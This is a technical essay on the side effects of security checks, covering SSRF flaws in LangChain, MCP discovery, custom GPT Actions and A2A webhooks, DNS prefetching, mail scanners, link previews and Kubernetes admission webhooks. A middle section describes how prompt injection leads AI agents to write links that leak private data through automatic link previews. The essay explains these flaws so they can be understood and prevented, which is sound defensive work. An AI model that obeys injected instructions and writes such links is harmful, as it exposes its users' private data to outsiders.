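The number of tokens an image uses can depend on its dimensions. If a message contained only the image's web address, LangChain's component for OpenAI models downloaded the image to measure it. Whoever supplied the address could therefore make the application's server send a request to it, even if it belonged to an internal machine or a metadata service. The developers disclosed this vulnerability in February as CVE-2026-26013.

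Token counting is a measurement made before a model call, not an approval check, and neither flaw let anyone get a forbidden action approved. It resembles an approval check in that it runs early and handles outside input, and a programmer would probably assume it only does arithmetic. Corgea's *LangChain affected by SSRF*, a copy of the developers' advisory, notes that counting can happen outside any model call, for example in logging or in managing a token budget. An application that rejects messages over budget would be using the count as part of a check.

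The impact was small. The SSRF was blind, meaning that LangChain never returned the downloaded content to the person who supplied the address. Files that weren't images failed when LangChain tried to read them as images, and a five-second time limit kept downloads from tying up the server for long. *CVE-2026-26013* (2026), an entry in GitLab's database of flaws in third-party software, rates the severity as low, with a score of 3.7.

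The developers' patch added a validation step, which rejected private addresses, metadata services and unsuitable types of link. It also limited downloads to 50 megabytes. But the new code worked in this order:

1. The validator looked up the host name and received a numeric network address.
2. It confirmed that this address was a public one and allowed the request.
3. The download code looked up the host name again and connected to whatever address it received.

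The owner of a host name controls the answers to these lookups and can change them at any time. The owner could therefore return a public address to the validator, which would correctly approve it, and then return an internal address to the download code, which would connect to it. Security engineers call this *DNS rebinding*. It exploits a *check-to-use gap*, an interval between checking something and using it in which it can change.

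The developers closed this gap, listed as CVE-2026-41488, in version 1.1.14 of the component in April. GitLab's *CVE-2026-41488* (2026) scores it 3.1, again low, because the program used the downloaded content only to find the image's dimensions and did not expose it. The gap allowed only blind probing, in which an outsider infers from timing or errors whether an internal machine is there.

The two scores are less comparable than they look. The same blind download underlies both flaws, but the first score counts a slight loss of availability and no loss of confidentiality, while the second counts the reverse. GCVE's *CVE-2026-41488* (2026) shows that CISA had recorded no exploitation of the rebinding flaw as of its April assessment. A statistical forecast in the same record put the chance of exploitation at about 0.2% as of October. The equivalent figure for GitLab's CI Lint flaw was about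 65% in June.

### What the usual defences leave open

The direct way to close LangChain's gap is to look up the name once, validate the address, and connect to that same address. *Server-Side Request Forgery (SSRF) Prevention*, a coding guide, describes this as GitLab's method. A name can have several addresses, so dipsylala's *CWE-918*, a set of notes on SSRF, recommends validating all of them and then connecting only to a validated one.

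Connecting directly to an IP address takes some care when the connection is encrypted. A website's certificate is normally tied to its name, so the program must still compare the certificate with the original name. UnveilTech's *SSRF defense in depth* warns that a simple implementation breaks this comparison. If connections then start failing, a developer may be tempted to turn off certificate checking, which would replace one weakness with another.

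Redirects can also bypass the validation. A public server can pass every test and then respond with a redirect to an internal address, which many programs follow automatically. OWASP advises turning redirects off. A program that needs them has to repeat the whole procedure, from lookup to connection, for each new address.

Looking up the name once ensures that the address checked is the address used, but someone still has to decide which addresses to permit. The usual rule blocks the ranges reserved for private networks, the machine itself and metadata services. It misses internal services with public addresses and outside services that trust requests from the company's servers. A filter that checks the text of a link can also fail, because the same address can be written in several ways and two programs may read the same link differently. Checking the numeric address just before connecting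 avoids many of these problems with link text.

OWASP prefers an *allow list*, which names the permitted destinations and blocks all others, and warns against relying on a list of forbidden ones. An allow list is clearly better for a component that connects to three known partners. It is little use to LangChain, whose users may send images from anywhere, or to a link checker that examines unfamiliar sites. Such programs mostly have to rely on blocking internal address ranges, so they also need network-level protection.

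An isolated proxy, a separate machine that sends all outgoing requests on behalf of the others, can provide that protection. If it has no route to the internal network, a forged request can't reach internal servers, even if the validation contains a mistake. The proxy can also perform the lookup and make the connection itself, so there are no longer two lookups that could return different addresses.

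The arrangement works only if every request goes through the proxy. A library that opens its own connection bypasses it, just as guard code can bypass the outbox in Cordon, so the network has to block direct connections. The proxy also must not hold valuable credentials. Capital One's firewall, which also relayed requests, could reach the metadata service and held a role that could read the bank's files.

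All three defences protect the internal network, but a check that uses them still sends DNS lookups and requests to outside servers. LangChain's February patch included a setting that turns off image downloads, and only this removes the side effect. The application then lacks the image's exact dimensions, which may make its token count less accurate.

### Requests before login in the Model Context Protocol

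Before an agent's software can use a remote MCP server that requires a login, it has to find out where to log in. The server, which may be run by a stranger, supplies web addresses, and the software fetches documents from them to learn the details. This step, called *discovery*, happens before the user has granted the server any access.

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, the project's official guidance, warns that a malicious server may supply internal addresses. Bastion's *MCP Security Best Practices*, a security company's summary, explains that such a server could control the sources of these addresses, and lists outgoing proxies among the remedies. The notes in spinchange's *MCP Security and Auth* add two more remedies, blocking private and reserved address ranges and requiring HTTPS, the encrypted form of HTTP, for every discovery address.

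Requiring HTTPS also helps prevent requests to internal servers. Cloud metadata services generally use plain HTTP, so the rule excludes them. The rule also makes DNS rebinding less effective. An internal machine normally cannot present a valid certificate for the outsider's host name, so the software ends the connection before sending the request. The attempted connection can still reveal that a machine is there. An internal service with a valid certificate for its own name would pass the HTTPS rule, so the guidance also needs the address ranges.

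At least one framework did not follow the guidance. It fetched discovery addresses without checking whether they were malicious or internal, according to an advisory reproduced in Vulners' *Spring AI MCP Security*. The advisory calls the missing protections mandatory. CraftedSignal's *CVE-2026-45609* adds that the flaw affected installations with Dynamic Client Registration turned on, a feature that lets new client software register itself automatically.

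The draft specification of MCP, a protocol that Anthropic created, lets client software identify itself with a web address. The authorization server, which handles logins, then fetches a document from that address to learn about the client. The specification warns that a malicious client could use this to make the server send requests to "private administration endpoints", and advises developers to consider the risk of server-side request forgery (SSRF).

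This fetch is fully a check, because the server needs the document to decide whether to deal with the client. The authorization server cannot use the remedy that GitLab apparently chose for its linter and limit the check to clients it has already identified, because the check is how it identifies them. Its developers have to instead control where the request can go.

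## DNS lookups, link scanners and link previews

A check restricted to public addresses usually still has to contact another server to learn about a link. Even a DNS lookup, the smallest such contact, can reveal to an email's sender that somebody has displayed the message.

### Who learns what from a DNS lookup

When a program looks up files.supplier.example, the query takes this route:

1. The program's machine sends the name to a *resolver*, a server that usually belongs to the company or its internet provider. The resolver's operator can see which machine asked.
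2. If the resolver has a recent answer in its cache, the query goes no further.
3. Otherwise the resolver starts with the servers at the root of the system, and each server refers it to the next. Their operators see some or all of the name.
4. The last server in the chain, the *authoritative name server*, holds the records for supplier.example. Its operator sees the full name, the time and the resolver's address, but usually not the address of the machine that asked.

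Anyone watching the network between the program and the resolver can normally read the host name too, even if the web page is encrypted. *Inspecting Claude Code’s Network Traffic with Linux Namespaces and MITM Proxying* explains that the name is sent unencrypted in the DNS query and again when the encrypted connection opens.

The owner of a domain chooses the host names under it and can put a different one in each recipient's copy of a message. The owner can then tell from a single DNS query whose copy caused it.

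### Roundcube: displaying a message was enough

A lookup can take several seconds if the resolver has to follow a long chain of servers. Browser developers introduced *DNS prefetching* to save this time. The browser looks up the hosts in a page's links before the reader clicks any of them. Mozilla's *Firefox3.1/DNS Prefetching Security Review* lists ordinary links among the page elements that trigger these lookups.

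Webmail programs display email as a web page, so browsers also prefetched the host names of links in messages. In January 2010, *CVE-2010-0464 roundcubemail* (Danen, 2010) recorded this as a vulnerability in Roundcube, an open-source webmail program. Versions up to 0.3.1 did not instruct the browser to skip host names in email. According to *MDVSA-2010:048* (2010), an advisory published that February by the Linux distributor Mandriva, this made it easier for outsiders to determine the reader's network location. That probably means the location of the DNS resolver, which identifies an employer or internet provider more often than a single computer.

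The reader did not have to click anything. Blocking remote images, a common way to keep senders from learning whether somebody has opened a message, made no difference because prefetching works from the links.

A web page can turn prefetching off with a single tag. The art site deviantART gave every user a separate host name, and Willison's *9th March 2011* (2011) notes that prefetching was causing an extra 10 billion DNS queries a month. Adding the tag saved the site $1,600 a month in fees.

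### What prefetching discloses about searches

*DNS Prefetching and Its Privacy Implications* (Krishnan and Monrose, 2010) showed that prefetching can also disclose what people search for. A page of search results lists about ten sites, and their names often contain words from the query. The browser looks up all the names at once, so related names enter the resolver's cache together.

The researchers had software type 50 searches into Firefox and Chrome at their university department. They then tried to reconstruct the searches from copies of the resolver's cache, which did not show who had asked. For "Human Cloning" their first guess was "cloning humans", and for "Gun Control" it was "gunbroker". With copies taken every five minutes, they reported a true positive rate of 85% and a false positive rate of 3%. With hourly copies, the rates were 72.5% and 14.5%.

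In another test, the researchers had no copy of the cache and could only query the resolver from outside to find out whether anyone had searched for one of ten chosen topics. The median success rate was 88% with prefetching on and 5% with it off. The 5% is an estimate, because they had no data on how often people click each search result and had to assume the probabilities.

These methods show only that one of a resolver's users made a search, which may reveal little if the resolver serves a large and varied population. The methods are also based on browsers from 2010. Even then, Firefox and Chrome appeared to skip prefetching on pages delivered over HTTPS, which most websites now use. Krishnan and Monrose nevertheless wanted browsers to turn prefetching off by default. Their follow-up, *An Empirical Study of the Performance, Security and Privacy Implications*, found that prefetching noticeably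 increased the load on name servers, "with questionable caching benefits".

Guard code can produce the same effects as prefetching. A filter that looks up every host name in a message sends much the same queries, and so does the deployment tool Helm when a template calls its DNS function. A guard that checks a page of search results for an agent would also add a group of related names to the resolver's cache.

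### Mail scanners that open the link

A mail scanner is a check in the strict sense, because it decides whether a message may go through. Microsoft's Safe Links, part of its security product for business email, scans links before delivery, and the recommended setting holds the message until the scan finishes. It checks again when the recipient clicks, because a harmless page can turn malicious after delivery. It also "detonates" links that have no established reputation, meaning it opens them in isolation to see what they do.

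This causes trouble when a link works only once. Many services email login or password-reset links that expire after the first visit, and the scanner may make that visit. Supabase, which provides login systems to app developers, warns that a scanner can use up such a link instantly, so the user gets an error saying the token is expired or invalid. *Safelinks Breaks One-Time Link Emailed to Me*, from Oregon State's IT staff, describes a way around the scanner for links users know to be legitimate, but warns that this also bypasses a safety measure.

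The scanner's visits can also affect people who never received the message. *Login Links in Emails and Safe Links Scanners*, a support article from the login provider Auth0, describes mass mailings with links to pages that start a login automatically. Scanners can open so many of these links that they use up the service's limit on login requests, and real users cannot log in until the limit resets.

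Supabase suggests that developers either email a code for the user to type in or link to a page where the user must press a button to confirm. Both follow the HTTP convention that a GET request should not change anything. In a discussion among developers of Drupal, a system for building websites, one participant argued that the project should delete the address that logs users in on a GET request and keep only the button. Another preferred an add-on module that had kept one-time links working for more than six months on a site with over 4,000 registered users.

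### RFC 8058 and one-click unsubscribing

Unsubscribe links had the same weakness. Bulk email can carry an unsubscribe address in its header, and anti-spam software often fetches every address it finds there. *Signaling One-Click Functionality for List Email Headers* (Levine and Herkula, 2017), the standard known as RFC 8058, explains that senders have no mechanical way to tell such a request from a person's. Senders therefore added a confirmation page that only a person would complete.

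The confirmation page stopped accidental unsubscribes but made leaving a list harder. People who find unsubscribing too difficult report the message as junk, which makes mail systems more likely to treat the sender's later messages as spam. Mail systems also could not unsubscribe people automatically, for example after a junk report or when a mailbox closed, because a person had to press the button.

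RFC 8058 separates the two kinds of request by their HTTP method. The sender adds a second header line to show that it supports one-click unsubscribing. A GET request to the unsubscribe address still returns the confirmation page, while a POST request with a short fixed text unsubscribes the recipient immediately. The mail system may send the POST only with the user's consent, but the standard does not specify how or when to obtain it.

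Other rules limit abuse. The sender must cryptographically sign both header lines. The address should include a code that outsiders cannot easily forge, to stop them from unsubscribing other people. The POST must not carry cookies, because they would let the sender link the request to the person's earlier browsing.

In *One-Click List-Unsubscribe Header* (2017), the Certified Senders Alliance, an organisation for bulk mailers, described the header's main benefit as ending an "unwanted side-effect" of anti-spam software checking links. Gmail now requires high-volume senders of marketing email to offer one-click unsubscribing, according to GlockApps' *RFC 8058 Explained*. But RFC 8058 does not cover links in the body of a message, and MailerLite, a mailing service, still warns in its help page *Email server link validation explained* that automatic clicking can unsubscribe people if the sender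 has chosen the "Unsubscribe immediately" setting.

The standard also does not stop the scanner's GET request from reaching the server's operator. Levine and Herkula acknowledge that anyone who sends email can make spam filters send such requests to other people's servers.

Requiring a POST works only if scanners do not send POSTs, and some apparently do. In berthub.eu's *Shifting Cyber Norms*, Bert Hubert writes that people came to accept software that visits links in email because it sent only GET requests, while a POST was supposed to require certainty that the user wanted it. He complains that Microsoft's security software now sends POSTs too. Developers' reports are anecdotal but consistent. On Stack Exchange in 2019, one developer reported getting past a client's mail scanner with a page that submitted its own form automatically. In June 2021, another reported that Microsoft seemed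 to be running a scanner that submitted such forms as well. A page that waits for a person to press a button should be more reliable, but a scanner that presses buttons would defeat that too.

### Link previews in messaging apps

When somebody posts a link in a chat, many apps show the page's title, a short summary and a picture. People can use this preview to judge the link before opening it, but software must have already opened the link to produce the preview.

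*Link Previews* (Mysk and Haj Bakry, 2020) compared popular chat apps on iOS and Android. The apps differed mainly in which machine opened the link.

| What opens the link | Apps in the 2020 study | What this discloses |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, until someone taps it | Threema, TikTok, WeChat, and Signal with previews off | Nothing before the tap |
| The sender's app | iMessage, Viber, WhatsApp, and Signal with previews on | The site learns the sender's network address |
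| The recipient's app | Two apps that the study does not name | The site learns the recipient's network address, and with it an approximate location |
| The app company's server | Discord, Facebook Messenger, Google Hangouts, Instagram, LINE, LinkedIn, Slack, Twitter and Zoom, among others | The company learns the link and copies some or all of the content |

Mysk and Haj Bakry considered previews generated by the recipient's app the most dangerous, because a stranger could learn someone's approximate location just by sending a message that the person then viewed. Both companies had fixed the problem or were working on it when the study came out. Previews generated by the sender's app are much safer, assuming people trust the links they send.

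Generating previews on a company's server hides users' IP addresses from the linked site, but it puts private documents at risk. If someone sends one person a link to a contract or a medical record, the server downloads the document too. Most companies in the study capped the download at between 15 and 50 megabytes, which is larger than most documents. Slack told the researchers that it kept previews for about 30 minutes, but most of the others did not say how long they kept the data.

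Facebook's servers had the loosest limits. The researchers sent a link through Instagram to a 2.6-gigabyte file on their own server, and several Facebook servers downloaded it repeatedly, for a total of about 24.7 gigabytes. Facebook replied that this was working as intended. Instagram's and LinkedIn's servers also ran JavaScript from the linked pages for at least 20 seconds.

LINE was a special case because it encrypted chats so that only the participants could read them, yet its app sent links from those chats to a LINE server. The server then passed both users' network addresses on to the linked site. After the researchers reported this, LINE stopped forwarding the addresses but kept making previews on its server, and explained in its FAQ how to turn them off.

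Mysk and Haj Bakry did this work in their spare time and covered only a few of the many apps with previews. Their results are for versions from 2020. By February 2021, Facebook had disabled link previews in Europe because they did not comply with European rules.

### Previews of links that an AI agent wrote

The assumption that senders trust their own links fails when the sender is an AI agent, because an outsider can influence which links the agent writes by hiding instructions in a web page or email that it reads (*prompt injection*). A link's address can also carry private information. If a person has to click the link before any data leaves, they have a chance to notice, but a preview removes that chance by fetching the link automatically.

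*Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps*, an early 2026 report by the AI security company PromptArmor, describes this effect. When an agent replied in a chat with such a link, the preview fetched it immediately and sent the private data to the outsider's server without anyone clicking. OpenClaw, an agent often used through messaging apps, was exposed in its default set-up with Telegram. TechNadu's *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews* adds that the risk extends to Slack, Discord, and Microsoft Teams with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents.

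PromptArmor also ran a public test page that recorded which apps fetched previews and let users report which agent had written the link. Because participants chose to take part, the results can show which combinations of agent and app leak, but not how common such leaks are.

Willison's *21st August 2024* (2024) had already publicly described how a link preview could leak data from a chatbot. It also passed on advice from the security researcher Johann Rehberger that apps posting to Slack can turn off previews for their own messages. OpenClaw has a similar setting for Telegram. PromptArmor would like messaging apps to let users control previews for each chat or channel, which would leave ordinary conversations unaffected.

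Guards on an agent's web tools would probably miss this leak. The agent only replies to its own user, an action that seldom needs approval. The messaging app or its server makes the web request afterwards, so the request is not one of the agent's tool calls.

### Safe Browsing: a check that sends part of a hash

A check can avoid contacting the site by using information someone has already collected. But unless the guard has its own copy, it must query whoever holds the information, and the query may disclose the link. Google's Safe Browsing service, which warns people about dangerous sites, has a fairly elaborate way to limit this disclosure.

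It relies on a *hash*, a fixed-length number that a program computes from an address. The same address always gives the same hash, but there is no practical way to calculate an unknown address from its hash. Kowatek's *Google’s Safe Browsing protection in Chrome goes real-time* reproduces Google's description of the process in its Chrome browser:

1. Chrome looks in its cache to see whether it already knows the address to be safe.
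2. If not, it converts the address into 32-byte hashes.
3. It cuts each hash down to its first 4 bytes, called the *prefix*.
4. It encrypts the prefixes and sends them off for checking.

Google returns the full hashes that begin with those prefixes and belong to dangerous addresses, and Chrome compares them with its own hashes on the user's machine.

A four-byte prefix can take 2³², or about 4.3 billion, values. If the web had a trillion addresses, each prefix would match about 230 of them, so a prefix alone would not identify the page. Google could still make a good guess if only one of the 230 were popular, and several prefixes from the same address would narrow the possibilities further.

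A relay between Chrome and Google, run by the internet infrastructure company Fastly, therefore hides who is asking. According to Google's developer documentation, Fastly can see the user's network address and Google can see the content of the request, but neither can see both. This holds only if the two companies do not pool their records.

The owner of the linked site learns nothing from the check. The user gets a warning if the address is on Google's list, but a site that Google has not yet found will pass. According to thenote.app's summary of Google's announcement, the company recommends a separate "Enhanced Protection" mode against newly created malicious sites and those that disguise themselves. Other developers who use Safe Browsing do not automatically get Chrome's level of privacy, because the relay is optional for them and one of the available methods sends Google the whole address.

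### OpenAI's index of public addresses

Safe Browsing checks links against lists of dangerous sites, but an agent can leak data through a link to a site that isn't on them. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (January 28, 2026) describes a check for this problem. OpenAI runs a crawler that records addresses it finds on the public web and has no access to users' conversations or accounts. When an agent is about to load an address automatically, the system looks for that exact address in the crawler's index. An address that was public independently of the conversation is unlikely to contain private data from it.

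If the address is in the index, the agent may load it. If not, the system either tells the agent to try another site or shows the user a warning. OpenAI rejected a plain list of trusted sites partly because many reputable sites redirect visitors elsewhere, and partly because people who see frequent false alarms learn to click through warnings.

The check looks up the address in OpenAI's own index and sends nothing to the linked site. The crawler had already contacted the site, without any user's data. OpenAI already processes the conversation, so the lookup presumably discloses nothing to a new party. Once an address passes, the agent's request reaches the site.

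OpenAI's guarantee covers only the quiet leaking of user data through the URL itself. A page that passes the check may still contain false information or hostile instructions. Rehberger's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, published on Embrace The Red, calls the design a significant improvement but not a complete solution, because an agent can still leak small amounts of information through its choice among permitted URLs. OpenAI acknowledges this in its technical paper. Rehberger had first reported the underlying problem to the company nearly three years earlier, and he found that some of its apps had lacked an earlier version of the protection.

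OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) explains that the user may see the information the agent would transmit before deciding. OpenAI applies this mechanism to page visits in its Atlas browser and to searches and page visits in Deep Research, its research agent.

Anthropic's Claude chat app instead limits its fetch tool to exact addresses that the user typed or that its search tool returned, according to Willison's *15th July 2026* (2026). This rule needs no separate index of the web, but the researcher Ayush Paul found a gap in it that could expose private data.

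### Claude Code's host-name check

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also checks links before fetching them, but it checks only the host name, not the full address. *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools* (2025), an independent account of how the tool worked in October 2025, reports that Claude Code sends the host name to Anthropic and receives a yes or no before it fetches the page. *Inspecting Claude Code's Network Traffic with Linux Namespaces and MITM Proxying* reports that the fetch goes directly from the user's machine to the site.

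The check therefore reveals nothing to the site and only the host name to Anthropic, not the rest of the address. The host name can still be sensitive, since an unusual one may identify a client or an unannounced project. The disclosure may surprise companies that run Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic explains in its desktop app documentation that the app sends conversation content only to the company's chosen provider in such set-ups, but that Claude Code still checks each fetched domain with Anthropic by default. Administrators can turn this check off.

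The rules behind the verdict are not public. *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools* suggests that Anthropic probably keeps a list of malicious domains and may also consider site owners' instructions to crawlers. If a page redirects to another host, Claude Code does not follow the redirect automatically, and the agent has to make a new tool call.

A check based only on the host name treats every page on that host the same, which is a problem when many strangers publish there. Miggo's *CVE-2026-54316* describes a flaw in a related part of Claude Code, its list of pre-approved hosts. The list included Hugging Face, where anyone can publish AI models, so the agent could fetch any page there without asking the user, and an outsider could use this to extract data. OpenAI's check on exact addresses is stricter, but it also stops legitimate pages that its crawler has not seen.

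Companies that turn off the check with Anthropic can still restrict where the agent goes. The desktop app has an allow list where administrators name the hosts that the agent's web and shell tools may reach.

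## Webhooks used as checks

When Claude Code sends a host name to Anthropic and waits for a yes or no, the code that produces the verdict runs on another organisation's server. Many systems get verdicts similarly, through webhooks. The service that is about to act automatically sends a request containing the proposed action to an address registered earlier. The program at that address, also called a webhook, replies with "allow" or "deny". Some AI agents' hooks also call a web address this way.

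Before it replies, the program that receives the webhook request can do anything its machine permits, such as writing to a database, emailing a manager or forwarding the request to another company. The caller receives only the verdict, so it can't tell whether the program did any of this or only compared two numbers. Even if the program only compares numbers, the check isn't pure, because the caller has already sent the proposed action out.

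### What Kubernetes sends to an admission webhook

Kubernetes documents this kind of check in unusual detail. It calls admission webhooks, such as the one in which ingress-nginx ran its configuration test, when someone asks to create, change or delete an object. It does this after checking who is asking and whether they have permission, but before storing anything. Requests that only read an object don't trigger the webhooks.

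According to Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control*, the request sent to the webhook contains the new object, the existing version if there is one, the operation, and the user's name and groups. The shortest valid reply contains an identifier copied from the request and an `allowed` field set to true or false. If the webhook runs outside the cluster, everything in the request leaves the cluster. An administrator can also register a webhook for every kind of object, which would include Secrets.

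ImagePolicyWebhook, a more specialised mechanism, checks the packaged software that a pod will run, so Kubernetes sends it much less data: the names of those packages, the pod's namespace (its section of the cluster) and any annotations that match a set pattern. Kubernetes can also reuse a verdict temporarily (for 50 seconds in the sample configuration), which reduces the number of requests.

Ordinary admission webhooks run in two rounds. Kubernetes first calls the *mutating* webhooks one after another, each of which may change the object, for example by filling in a default value. It then calls the *validating* webhooks in parallel, which can only accept or refuse the request. A single refusal in either round ends the request.

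### Repeated calls and later refusals

A mutating webhook can run more than once for the same request. Suppose one webhook sets a policy on every container in a pod, and a later webhook adds another container. The new container lacks the policy unless Kubernetes calls the earlier webhook again. Developers can allow this with the `reinvocationPolicy` setting, which is off by default. Kubernetes does not guarantee exactly one extra call.

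Mutating webhooks must be *idempotent*, meaning that processing the same object again changes nothing further. Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* gives the example of a webhook that adds a helper container only if the pod does not already have one with that name. A webhook that puts the current time in the container's name is not idempotent, because every call adds another container. The guide also warns that a webhook can trigger itself. If it handles all requests and creates an event record for every change it makes, Kubernetes will also send it the request to create that record.

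A webhook's approval also does not guarantee that the object will be created. Another webhook may reject it, the write to storage may hit a conflict, or the server may lose power. The approving webhook cannot determine in advance whether any of this will happen.

Kubernetes waits ten seconds for a webhook's reply by default, and 30 at most. If no reply arrives in time, it either rejects the request, which is the default, or continues without the verdict. In both cases, the webhook may have finished its work, including any side effects, but replied too late.

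Some of Kubernetes' built-in checks have side effects. One optional admission controller, NamespaceAutoProvision, creates a namespace whenever a request refers to one that does not exist. If a later check rejects the request, the new namespace presumably stays.

### The sideEffects field

Kubernetes offers a dry run, in which a request goes through the usual checks but the object is not stored. A dry run would be misleading if webhooks made real changes during it, so each webhook's configuration has a `sideEffects` field. For new webhooks, the field must be set to `None` or `NoneOnDryRun`. The field's definition, which the database company Materialize reproduces in its code documentation, also allows `Some` and `Unknown` for webhooks created through an older version of the interface.

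| Value | What the webhook's author declares | What Kubernetes does with a dry run |
|---|---|---|
| `None` | Calling the webhook has no side effects | Calls the webhook |
| `NoneOnDryRun` | The webhook may have side effects, but suppresses them in a dry run | Calls the webhook and tells it that this is a dry run |
| `Some` or `Unknown` | The webhook has side effects, or the author does not say | Rejects the request without calling the webhook |

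Rejecting the dry run is better than skipping the webhook, because without the webhook the dry run could approve an object that would be rejected in a real request.

The rejection can disrupt other software. *Juju 2.8 creates admission webhook without dry run support* (Koski, 2020) reports a problem between Juju, a tool for deploying applications, and Istio, which manages network traffic between services. Juju had installed an admission webhook without dry-run support. Istio tests the existing infrastructure while starting up, and one of its components could not finish its setup because of this webhook. Juju's developers released a fix.

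The value in the field is a promise by the webhook's author. Kubernetes does not verify it and could hardly do so, because the code may run on a machine that Kubernetes does not control. Some authors may make the promise without knowing it. Kopf is a framework for writing programs that manage Kubernetes objects. Its `side_effects` option defaults to false, according to Kopf's *Admission control*, so a developer who never thinks about the question declares that the webhook has no side effects.

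A webhook can also accurately declare `None` without being pure. The sample refusal in Kubernetes' documentation, presumably a joke, tells a user that the request failed because it is Tuesday and the user's name starts with A. A webhook that applied this rule could have no side effects and still give different verdicts on the same request on different days.

### A quota reserved for a pod that never ran

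The Kubernetes documentation calls counting usage against a quota the "canonical example" of why an admission check may need a side effect. For example, a research team might have a quota of eight graphics processors (GPUs) and be using six.

1. A developer asks Kubernetes to create a pod with two GPUs.
2. Kubernetes sends the object to two validating webhooks in parallel. One enforces the quota, and the other checks where the pod's software comes from.
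3. The quota webhook calculates 6 + 2 = 8, which is within the limit. It records eight GPUs as in use and allows the pod.
4. The software webhook refuses the pod because its software comes from an unapproved source, so Kubernetes rejects the request.
5. A colleague asks for two GPUs with approved software. The quota webhook calculates 8 + 2 = 10 and refuses, although two GPUs are free.

The side effect of the check in step 3 caused the wrong verdict in step 5. To repair such errors, Kubernetes requires every webhook with side effects to have a *reconciliation* mechanism, a process that periodically compares the webhook's records with the actual state of the cluster. Here it would count the GPUs of the existing pods and change the record from eight to six. The colleague's next attempt would then succeed. Because the process makes a fresh count each time, it corrects errors whatever their cause,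 including crashes and lost replies.

If the count happens after the webhook has approved a valid pod but before Kubernetes has stored it, reconciliation erases a reservation that the pod is about to use, and the team could exceed its limit. One way to avoid this is to skip very recent reservations during reconciliation.

Kubernetes' built-in quota check once had much the same fault as the example. *Quota usage increases when request>limit and return to the original status* (Wang, 2016) describes a pod that requested 512 mebibytes of memory but set its own maximum at 256. Kubernetes rejected the pod as invalid, but the quota showed one pod and 512 mebibytes in use until the figures returned to zero about four and a half minutes later. Derek Carr, the developer assigned to the bug, explained that the validity test ran after the quota check and that the next reconciliation pass corrected the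 count. Wang had confirmed a fix by July 2017, and the error message suggests that the quota check now rejects such a pod before counting it toward the quota.

The designers had expected this kind of error. An early Kubernetes proposal for quotas notes that recorded usage may exceed real usage when a request fails late, and assigns a background program to correct it. According to the proposal, this would be necessary until the underlying database could change several records in one step.

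Another option is to record the usage later. Chekrygin (2025), in *Deferred ResourceQuota Validation and Usage Tracking*, points out that Kubernetes counts a pod against the quota on admission, even if the pod then waits indefinitely for a machine. In his example, two waiting pods use up a team's whole processor quota, so Kubernetes refuses a third, although nothing is running. He proposes counting processors and memory only when Kubernetes assigns the pod to a machine. That would move the side effect out of the admission check, but several pods could then pass before the count catches up. Chekrygin would keep a temporary count that errs on the high side, and accepts that Kubernetes will sometimes refuse a pod unnecessarily.

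Reconciliation works only on records that the operator can count again and correct. It could not unsend an email telling the team's manager that the GPUs had run out, or restart work that the colleague abandoned after the refusal.

Many checks do not need a webhook. Kubernetes can evaluate short rules, written in a restricted expression language, inside its own server. The Kubernetes project recommends this method wherever possible. These rules are much closer to pure checks than webhooks are. They suit simple logic, such as requiring a label or limiting the number of copies, but a check that has to query an outside system still needs a webhook.

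### Registering or testing a webhook makes a server send a request

In Kubernetes, an administrator supplies the webhook's address, but many online services let any user supply one. These services then send requests from their own networks to addresses that users chose, which is the basic condition for server-side request forgery (SSRF).

Services often send a request before the webhook is in real use. In a *verification challenge*, the service sends a unique value to the new address, and the program there must send it back. The reply shows that whoever runs the program expects the messages. A *test button* sends a trial request so the user can see whether the setup works. Both features verify an address by contacting it, so they have to send the request before the address is verified.

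A test button can expose more than a verification challenge, because someone debugging a connection wants to see the error code and the full response. If the address belongs to an internal server, showing the response lets an outsider read that server's data. A verification challenge only has to report success or failure, so it need not allow more than blind SSRF.

In November 2025, SecurityWeek reported a server-side request forgery (SSRF) flaw in custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users tailor to a particular purpose. Jacob Krut, an engineer at the security company Open Security, found the flaw while building one. A feature called Actions lets a custom GPT call outside services at addresses its creator supplies, and OpenAI had not validated these addresses properly. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Exploited Through SSRF Flaw in Custom GPT Actions* adds that a built-in "Test" button sent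 the requests directly from OpenAI's infrastructure.

Krut queried the metadata service of Azure, Microsoft's cloud. According to OODA Loop's *ChatGPT Vulnerability Exposed Underlying Cloud Infrastructure*, this could have exposed access tokens for OpenAI's cloud infrastructure. OpenAI rated the flaw high severity and fixed it quickly after receiving the report through its bug bounty program.

LibreChat, a chat application modelled on ChatGPT, had similar flaws in a feature also called Actions. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-66201*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, a logged-in user with access to the feature could reach addresses open only to LibreChat's server, including cloud metadata services. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-69222*, the default configuration did not limit which services an action could contact, so agents could reach internal components included in the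 standard installation. The developers fixed both flaws. Neither description mentions a test button, so removing such buttons would not be enough if the feature itself accepts any address.

### Agent2Agent push notifications

Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol that lets AI agents from different developers pass tasks to one another. Some tasks take hours or days, so the client can register a webhook instead of staying connected. The server working on the task then sends a *push notification* to the webhook when, for example, the task finishes or needs more input.

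A2A's guide to long-running tasks warns developers not to blindly trust webhook addresses from clients. A malicious client could supply the address of an internal service, or of an unrelated website that the server's notifications would help overwhelm. The guide suggests an allow list where feasible, firewall rules that limit outgoing requests, and a verification challenge before the server sends any real notification.

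The suggested challenge is a GET or OPTIONS request. Both are safe methods, but the challenge still goes to an address that an outsider chose, so it could enable SSRF. To prevent that, the server must validate the address before sending the challenge. The guide lists its measures without specifying this order.

The release candidate for version 1.0 of the A2A protocol advises servers to reject private address ranges, the server's own machine and *link-local* addresses, which usually include cloud metadata services. This validation is a "SHOULD", whereas including the agreed login credentials in each notification is a "MUST". A developer with a considered reason could therefore leave out the address validation and still comply.

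A2A's *Security Guide* for its official .NET development kit states that the kit stores webhook addresses but does not validate them. The application's developer must block internal addresses, verify ownership, limit retries and write the code that sends the notifications. The guide recommends validating an address before storing or using it, and calls a firewall on outgoing requests the strongest protection.

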